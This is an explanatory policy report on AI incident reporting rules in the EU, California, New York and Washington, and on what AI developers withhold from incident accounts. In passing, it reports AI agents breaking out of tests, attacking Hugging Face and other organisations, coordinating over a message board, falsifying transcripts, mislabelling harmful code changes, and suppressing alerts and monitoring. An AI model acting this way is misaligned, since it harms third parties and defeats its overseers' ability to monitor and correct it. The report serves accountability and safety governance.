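In its infrastructure report, Anthropic identified three definite faults and explained how it had dealt with each. In the GPT-4o report, OpenAI could only suggest how its changes to training had combined to cause the problem. The difference may have little to do with how open the companies were, because a suspected cause in training is much harder to test than a routing error.

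Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity tests only partly fits this pattern. It explains very little about the engineering fault behind the incidents. It doesn't say what Anthropic and Irregular each thought the other had agreed to, which another company would need to know to avoid the same misunderstanding. It covers the models' behaviour at far greater length, with dozens of experiments, but doesn't identify a definite cause. Across these accounts, the explanations of engineering faults are more certain than those of model behaviour, but not always more detailed.

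Reports vary most in how they cover staff decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic each described going ahead with a version that people preferred despite a weak sign of trouble, and both called the decision a mistake. These admissions are useful, and another developer could respond by deciding before a launch how much weight to give such signs. But both decisions were fairly easy to defend at the time, because most test results were good.

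The accounts include much less about lapses that would be harder to defend. xAI didn't explain how someone got past its review, and OpenAI didn't explain why staff let the tests continue after they saw agents exchanging messages in June 2026. Technical difficulty is a poor excuse for these omissions, because a company can normally check its own records to find out who edited a prompt, and it can ask its on-call staff why they let a test continue.

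## What do laws and official forms require developers to report?

Two laws, the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), currently require developers of frontier models to report certain incidents to a government. New York and Illinois will add their own rules at the start of 2027. In October 2026 the US government published voluntary practices and began designing a reporting process. Legal requirements could make developers disclose what they tend to leave out of voluntary accounts, such as why staff let a test continue. So far they mostly don't, because few incidents must be reported and the American forms are very short.

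| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Due from August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay the high-risk rules | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
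| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | No legal deadline |
| White House reporting process | Officials are still designing it | "Immediately", according to the task force |

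### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The company that puts such a system on the market has to report. The company has often built the system on another developer's model, so it may know little about how the model was trained.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the trigger, which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

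- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Industry has complained that many of these terms are vague. The word "indirectly" is useful, though, since it means a company can't avoid reporting just because a doctor acted on the software's bad advice. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, malfunctions can include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour.

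A company sends its report to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident happened. Standard Intelligence's *Serious Incident Reporting* gives the deadlines as two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and for very widespread breaches, ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other incidents. The company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must also notify the European Commission.

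The Commission published a draft form for these reports in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* calls the form "extensive" and advises companies to keep their documentation up to date, since they will have little time to gather it after an incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the purposes of the reporting duty as early warning for authorities, accountability, prompt correction and transparency, and does not include teaching other companies among them.

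Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those rules include the test for which systems count as high-risk, so the reporting duty has little effect until they apply.

### The EU's form for general-purpose models

Article 55 places a separate duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate.

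Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out what "relevant information" means. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta declined in 2025. Signatories agree to report:

1. the start and end dates, or best estimates of them
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
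4. the model involved
5. the available material that shows how the model was involved
6. what the developer has done or plans to do
7. what the developer recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, which covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other factors behind those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
9. related patterns from the developer's own monitoring, such as data on near misses

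The first report needs only items 1 to 7. It is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If some information isn't available yet, the developer must note what is missing, much as air accident investigators do. It must keep its records for at least five years.

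The Commission published a matching form in November 2025, with fields for the chain of events and the root cause analysis. Filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

No other official form for AI incidents covers causes in as much depth as Commitment 9. Of the ten items of evidence that help explain a frontier model's failure, it explicitly covers the prompts, the safeguards and the fix. It doesn't specifically mention the agent's permissions, recent changes to training, earlier warnings to staff or how often the behaviour recurs. A conscientious developer would include all of these in the root cause analysis, but a reluctant one could describe only a single clever prompt. The item on near misses is also limited, because developers have to supply the data only after a serious incident.

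### Did the EU rules cover the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI notified the AI Office that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the law required this. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the attack arguably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused none of the four listed kinds of harm. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents of this type may not be.

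The Act also exempts research, and this exemption may apply because the agents were taking an internal test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

By contrast, OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", as of September 2026, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

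The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that the AI Office had opened an investigation, but the Commission said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. They could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A formal case might produce a fuller explanation of the attack, but the reporting rules would not require the Commission to share it with other developers.

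### California's short form

SB 53 applies to "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

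A California Assembly committee's analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under California's frontier AI law, loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. Summaries can make the law sound broader, as when Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control as an example of a reportable incident.

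Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page shows that the office is collecting reports through a secure website. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

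The law requires a report to include only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require a cause, a model version or a remedy. "The AI model issued an incorrect deletion command" would come close to meeting the description requirement. Developers may amend a report if they learn more, but they don't have to. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which gives a company a reason to file on time but not to write more than the minimum.

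Few people will see the reports. The text of the act exempts them from the state's public records law (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). CalMatters (2025) reports that even then, they may be redacted to protect trade secrets.

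Other developers will get only an annual report with anonymised, combined information, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may contain very little, since Fischer and Presta found that no known case of an agent breaking out of its test clearly met the definition.

According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. Three of the law's four triggers plainly don't apply, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The deception trigger is closer, because agents falsified transcripts and gave harmful code changes innocent descriptions, and their test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the behaviour must also demonstrate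 a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't explain how to measure the increase. A developer that wants to avoid reporting can therefore always argue that its model's deception didn't meet this condition.

Some of this information could also appear in other reports that SB 53 requires. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. OpenAI would find it hard to write an honest summary for the third quarter of 2026 without mentioning Hugging Face. But these summaries are confidential too, and a summary of risk is a poor substitute for an account of one event.

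*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, concludes that California still needs to make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the sorting of incoming reports as an open question.

### New York narrowed its definition

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will both give developers 72 hours to report. Fischer and Presta describe both as using essentially California's definition, so the shorter deadline will apply to the same small set of events.

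The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader, also covering certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of the controls on it. The Hugging Face attack might well have qualified under that wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

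Reports under New York's RAISE Act will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like California's reports, they need little more than a date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description. A developer could easily write one within 72 hours, but would seldom know the cause by then. The Act would be more useful to other companies if it also required a second report once the developer had found the cause.

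### What Washington began in October 2026

The United States has no federal law that generally requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that existing duties cover only incidents with particular consequences. For example, a company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states have laws on leaks of personal data. The disclosure to investors covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely financial impact, so an engineer would learn little from it about why an agent misbehaved.

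Soon after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a live State Department website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to notify federal officials. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days began in October, they will end in February 2027. There is no public form yet, and nobody has explained what would happen to a company that didn't report.

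The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Its definition of a "control incident" doesn't require harm and covers training, evaluation and use, so it would clearly include the Hugging Face attack. The definition also covers near misses.

According to Hoefer, the practices call for preserved evidence, tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, root cause analysis and an after-action report. Three of the ten practices are about reporting. Developers should coordinate with the parties affected, notify the government and share information publicly. NIST, NSA and CISA also want companies to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, and to decide in advance how to score severity. The agencies list severity scores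 as future work, so two companies could still score the same event differently.

A recent case shows why the advice about affected parties matters. Fischer and Presta report that after one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

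A federal process could also replace some state reporting. A provision of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer could then comply with the designated federal standards instead, even if no report went to California. Companies would fill in one form rather than several, but California might not learn of incidents unless federal officials passed the reports on.

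### Why a trigger based on harm misses so much

The table below applies the triggers to three events: the Hugging Face attack, the invented pharmacy case in which an engineer cancelled a deletion the agent had attempted, and the version of that case in which a diabetic patient ended up in hospital. It assumes that the pharmacy's agent runs on a frontier model but is not a high-risk system under EU law.

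| Rule | Hugging Face attack | Cancelled deletion | Patient in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Probably not | No | No |
| EU, Article 55 | Disputed; OpenAI notified | No | Probably |
| California | No, according to officials | No | Possibly, as a loss of control that caused injury |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Probably not | No | Possibly |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes | Yes, as an incident or near miss | Yes |

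The two pharmacy columns differ only because the engineer read a request before approving it in one case and not in the other. That difference does not affect the risk to the developer's other customers.

These triggers work especially poorly for testing, which is meant to find failures before anyone gets hurt. If a developer discovers in a sealed environment that its model disables monitoring, there is no victim and often nothing that legally counts as an incident, but the finding may apply to a version that millions of people already use. Merken and Scarcella conclude that the company may have no clear obligation to disclose what it found. Outsiders may never have seen a model that is in training or used internally, so journalists and customers are unlikely to report failures that the developer does not disclose.

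A break-in can also go unnoticed, as it did at two of the organisations that Anthropic's models got into. If a law requires a report only after serious damage is proven, a company has little reason to look for such break-ins.

The US rule for medical devices and aviation's test for serious incidents are precedents for requiring a report based on what could have happened. Both depend on judgement, but so does deciding whether a model has shown a "materially" higher catastrophic risk.

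### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published its brief on 18 September 2026. It notes that the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the victims and government testers. Mandatory reporting was not the source, even though several jurisdictions already required it. GovAI recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
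2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry

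Requiring developers to report more kinds of incidents would, by itself, produce more reports like California's, which contain a date and a paragraph. The rules on preserving data matter more for finding causes, because no reporting deadline could have recovered the records missing at OpenAI.

Attributing an agent's actions to its operator deserves more attention than it gets. If an agent carried a mark that reliably identified its operator, a victim such as Hugging Face could call the right company within hours. A rogue agent might hide or forge the mark, so logs that the agent cannot alter would still be necessary.

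Mandatory independent investigation would be the largest change. The EU's rules do not require it, and METR's work at OpenAI depended on the company's consent. Governments would have to decide how serious an incident must be to trigger an investigation, and to find enough qualified investigators.

### Would wider triggers do more harm than good?

The first argument against a broad reporting duty is the workload. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compares AI incidents with cyberattacks on a company. A company that defines an attack too narrowly will miss real ones, but too broad a definition creates unnecessary work for its security team. A complicated definition is also dangerous, because attackers can do more damage while staff work out whether an event counts as an attack.

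If a developer ran 100,000 agent tasks a day and the agent exceeded its instructions in one out of every 1,000, a rule that required reporting every such action would produce 100 reports a day. Most would describe something trivial, such as an agent opening the wrong folder, and a government office with a handful of staff could easily overlook a report of stolen credentials.

A broad duty might also discourage voluntary warnings. An engineer can now tell a counterpart at another company about a worrying test result without deciding whether it meets a legal definition. Under a broad duty, lawyers would want to review the message first if the result might be reportable. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. In the worst case, a company might stop running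 tests that could produce reportable results.

This second argument would be stronger if voluntary warnings worked well. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Developers may be warning one another privately, but outsiders can't tell how often. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, but found the details of how they use it unclear.

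The workload argument is a good reason not to require a separate report for every odd action, but a weak one for excluding cases in which an agent broke into another company's computers. Even in 2026, there were few enough of those for officials to read every report. NASA handles far more aviation reports by fully analysing only some of them. Regulators could similarly require prompt reports of near misses in which few safeguards remained, and accept regular totals for the rest. California already receives quarterly summaries that could include those totals. Some companies would still underreport, but at present they can legally leave out nearly all of these events.

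### Who learns the cause?

| Rule | Does the developer have to explain the cause? | Does the explanation reach other developers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | It must investigate after reporting | Not routinely |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Yes, with a chain of events and a root cause analysis | Not routinely |
| California | No | No; only anonymised annual information from 2027 |
| New York | No | No duty to send them the reports |
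| NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes, but the practices are voluntary | Yes, if the developer follows the advice to share publicly |
| White House process | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

The EU asks the most detailed questions about causes, but the answers go to officials. The AI Office could still learn from them and warn developers about a pattern without publishing anyone's report, as NASA does with its alerts. GovAI complains that the rules don't require developers to share the lessons routinely, so other companies can't count on receiving them.

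The federal practices are the only ones in the table that combine root cause analysis with a request to share information publicly, but they let the developer choose what to publish. If Michael's team wants its process to prevent repeat incidents, it could require a short technical summary for other developers alongside the confidential report. This requirement would be easier to add now, while officials are still designing the form, than after companies have built their procedures around it.

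## Which disclosures do AI developers resist, and why?

AI developers tend to leave the same kinds of information out of their incident reports. In a few cases the refusal is documented, as in a lawsuit or a redaction. More often the information is missing, and outsiders can only guess whether the company was protecting a secret, was avoiding embarrassment, or had never written it down.

### Raw chains of thought

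OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research read the raw reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, but allowed only 30 raw excerpts into the public report. Anthropic published one transcript from its cybersecurity incidents and withheld the others.

Developers worry about distillation, training one model on another's outputs. A chain of thought is especially useful for this because it contains the working as well as the answer. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw chain of thought from users. That reason makes sense for a product that answers millions of questions, and it might justify keeping 1,300 very long transcripts private. It is a much weaker reason for withholding a hundred excerpts about one attack, because a rival could learn very little from them.

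A better argument against routinely publishing models' reasoning is that a developer who expects reporters to quote it has a motive to train the models to write reasoning that reads well. The models could then learn to leave out the passages investigators most need. Giving investigators private access largely avoids this problem. Investigators should also choose which excerpts to publish, since a company could pick the ones that make its model look confused and leave out the ones that make it look deceptive.

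### Training data and methods

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data, including its sources and approximate size. xAI sued the state just before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI has since told an appeal court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. xAI has nevertheless posted a summary, which names broad groups such as public internet data.

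xAI has not yet persuaded a court. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for the company. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that xAI had made broad claims about the importance of training data without identifying specific harms. The judge did see a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later.

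Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their training data summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that complying would destroy its trade secrets. But those summaries are very general, so they don't show that publishing a detailed one would be harmless.

A list of data sources would do little to explain why an agent deleted a database, but the case matters for incident reports because xAI also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech. Sokhansanj warns that if this argument succeeded, it could call into question the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, has filed a brief opposing xAI's position. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control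 what the public can learn about their systems and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

Information generally qualifies as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An account of a training mistake could meet that test, since a rival who read it could avoid the same mistake. But incident reports are meant to help others avoid mistakes, so a benefit to rivals isn't enough reason to withhold one. A developer has a stronger case for withholding an account that would also reveal how to build a better model.

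A developer can usually explain a training mistake without publishing its training data. Anthropic disclosed that it had left out of Mythos 5's training any exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not complete a task. Other developers can act on this without seeing the exercises. If outsiders need to check such a claim, they can search the training data on the developer's computers and publish only the result. OpenAI removed some details of its main model's training from METR's report, citing intellectual property, and readers can't judge how valuable those details were.

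Developers may resist disclosure because they fear lawsuits, as well as to protect secrets. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The New York Times was already suing OpenAI over copyright. It is reasonable to suspect that fear of more lawsuits played a part, but this is an inference, not OpenAI's stated reason.

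### Access to the model

METR could not re-run the tasks from the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had restricted access to the main model. OpenAI had an obvious security reason, since the model had just broken into another company. Anyone who stole its weights could also use it without safeguards.

These are good reasons not to hand over the model, but investigators don't need a copy. OpenAI's staff could run the model in a sealed environment on OpenAI's computers, while the investigators chose the tasks and received the complete results. The remaining objection is the cost of computing power for long agent runs, which the two sides could limit by agreeing on the number of runs in advance.

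### Figures that reveal scale

OpenAI also removed the agents' exact budgets and some figures about the scale of its tests from METR's report. A rival that knew how many agents ran and how much computing each was allowed could estimate OpenAI's spending on this kind of research. Anthropic published how many test runs and transcripts it had searched, so developers can release at least some large totals.

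A count of failures is hard to interpret without the total number of runs. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty failures would be a rate of 1% if there were 8,000 runs, but 0.001% if there were 8 million. Readers would also need to know what OpenAI counted as losing control.

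A company can publish a rate and the sample size behind it without revealing its total spending. It could give totals as ranges, which AB 2013 already allows for dataset size. A regulator or investigator could see the exact figures.

### Safeguards and unpatched flaws

The security argument for withholding details is strongest while attackers can still exploit a flaw. Microsoft was right to keep quiet about EchoLeak until it had repaired Copilot. It may have then limited its public entry to one sentence because it worried about variations on the attack, but this is a guess.

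A developer that promises to disclose a flaw in its model only once the flaw is completely fixed might never have to disclose it. Wei and Heim note that companies can often patch security holes, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. If a safeguard fails in 2% of attempts and retraining reduces this to 0.5%, the developer could still argue that the flaw isn't fixed.

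A publication deadline would help. Security researchers commonly give a supplier about 90 days' notice before they publish a flaw. A developer could immediately say what kind of safeguard had failed, privately warn companies with similar systems, and release the details on a fixed date unless a regulator agreed to a delay.

### User conversations and the names of victims

Privacy is a good reason to withhold user conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, finances and relationships, and removing a name may not hide someone whose circumstances are unusual. Sharing conversations also carries legal risk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) reports that a California resident sued OpenAI in May 2026 for allegedly sharing users' ChatGPT queries with the two companies through tracking software. The case does not concern incident reports,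 but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to be careful with any conversation.

But the instruction that led to an incident may contain nothing personal. The pharmacy could publish "remove duplicate prescriptions from the test copy" and leave out every patient's record. If the personal details matter, the developer can paraphrase them or ask the user's permission. Privacy is also a poor reason for withholding transcripts of internal tests, which often involve no real users.

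Those transcripts may still contain information about victims. Anthropic at first withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had broken into. Naming a victim could attract other attackers before the victim has repaired its systems. Most readers need to know what kind of system the agent entered and which weakness it used, but they seldom need the victim's name. But if the agent got in through a supplier's product, other customers need to know which product it was.

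The victim itself must always hear, since it may not have noticed the break-in.

### Staff decisions and ignored warnings

Companies seldom give a reason for leaving out staff decisions, such as OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the tests continue. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits are the obvious explanations, but OpenAI has not confirmed either.

There is a case for protecting individuals. Wei and Heim cite research showing that people hesitate to report for fear of reprisals, even when the reporting system is anonymous. If a government report must identify the person who made a mistake, staff may also be less willing to tell their own managers about mistakes.

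Leaving out names should meet most of this concern. OpenAI could report that the engineers on call saw the agents' messages, and explain what they concluded from them and which written rule, if any, they followed. Members of a small team would still know whom the report meant, but other companies could compare the rule with their own. The company would remain exposed, because a clear account of an ignored warning may also be evidence of negligence.

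### What California used against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He accuses the company of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

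The lawsuit gives companies reason to fear liability, because many of its allegations match information that OpenAI had disclosed or helped others disclose. The table draws on Boone and Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

| Allegation | Where the information had appeared |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 joined the attack | METR's report, which OpenAI had agreed to |
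| The agents took about 17,600 actions | Hugging Face's timeline |
| OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the preceding weeks | OpenAI's August report describes several |
| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI's disclosure in October |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | OpenAI's research report in November |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office |
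| OpenAI's monitoring fell short of its own policy | The policy is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |

A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been harder to sue if it had published less. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

But silence would not have kept OpenAI out of trouble. In early August, before OpenAI had published its technical report, 15 state attorneys general demanded that it stop the tests that had led to the hack until it showed it could control them (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Hugging Face had already published its own account. At the end of September, California also used its power to demand documents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

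In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of "refusing to provide detailed information about the full universe of incidents". The company allegedly answered the state's demands with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and made an extensive effort to be transparent, and no court has yet examined the exchange.

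Publishing can also help a company defend itself. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in OpenAI's published account, its own staff found the stolen credentials while following up an alert. In a dispute like this, the company can cite a detailed report written before the lawsuit.

The financial risk is hard to estimate. California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might instead count a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading promise. OpenAI could also lose far more than the penalties if it had to give up profits or redesign its tests.

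The lawsuit shows that a company's candour can make it easier to sue, but no court has ruled on the claims, so it is not yet known whether candour also helps plaintiffs win.

### What the companies propose

In an issue brief published on 12 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, the Frontier Model Forum argued that companies will share less if they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. The Forum, which is the developers' association, wants governments to require reports only of precisely defined incidents and to leave most near misses and early warning signs to voluntary exchanges. It also argues that sharing information in those exchanges should not trigger a duty to report it.

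That last request is reasonable if it means that a company doesn't create a new duty by warning a rival. It would be harmful if it let companies avoid an existing duty by sharing the information first. The Forum's members have an interest in the answer because they would have to file the reports.

The members already have a private channel. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, and the Forum has tried it out among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not on the list. The agreement covers:

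- **Vulnerabilities**, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards
- **Threats**, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- **Capabilities of concern**, including help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and autonomous action by models

Recipients may use the information only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving monitoring, testing models and planning responses to incidents. A company that learned of a new weakness could test its own model for it, but could not use the information to design a better product.

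These limits also address competition law. When competitors exchange commercial information, authorities may suspect them of coordinating prices or product launches. The Forum developed legal and technical arrangements that it says protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules. Competition law is a good reason to keep release dates and prices out of the exchange, but a weak reason to withhold the cause of a past accident.

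The agreement could cover much of what happened at OpenAI, since autonomous hacking is a capability of concern. But it has no category for staff decisions or ignored warnings, so a member could describe how an agent escaped without mentioning that an engineer had seen the first signs weeks earlier.

Little is known about how much the companies use the channel. The Forum reports that it has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but gives no figures or examples. The brief came out too early to cover the summer's incidents. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's public announcement in July, so the announcement probably prompted the search. Neither company has mentioned an earlier warning through the private channel.

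### Different versions for different readers

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* summarises a proposal, led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, for "differential disclosure", in which the amount of detail a developer shares depends on who receives it. The table shows one way to apply this to the information that developers resist releasing.

| Information | Public | Other developers | Regulator | Outside investigator |
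|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Excerpts from the main decisions | More excerpts | Further excerpts on request | Complete transcripts, read at the developer's premises |
| Training | Suspected cause in general terms | The kind of task and reward involved | List of recent changes | Searches of the training data |
| Model access | Results of re-runs | A test they can run on their own models | Results and method | Supervised re-runs |
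| Scale | Rates, sample sizes and rough totals | The same | Exact figures | Exact figures |
| Safeguards and flaws | The type of safeguard that failed; details later | Early details if they are exposed too | Details and a date for the repair | Tests of the repair |
| User conversations | Paraphrase | Paraphrase | Redacted text | Original text, if the law and contracts allow |
| Third parties | The type of organisation | Any faulty product they may also use | Names | Names and their evidence |
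| Staff decisions | What staff knew and why they went ahead | The same | Roles and internal rules | Interviews |

Under this arrangement, a developer could publish almost nothing and claim that the details are in another version. The public version should therefore list each important omission and the reason for it, as METR's report did for its redactions. Someone who has read the fullest version should also confirm that the public one is fair.

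### Who should receive the confidential version?

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, which hold companies to account. Agencies that can't punish companies usually run the systems intended for learning, partly because people trust these agencies more. A regulator may also be reluctant to invite reports that could make its own work look bad.

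NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation is the best-known success. But when the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having a neutral organisation receive the reports was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join.

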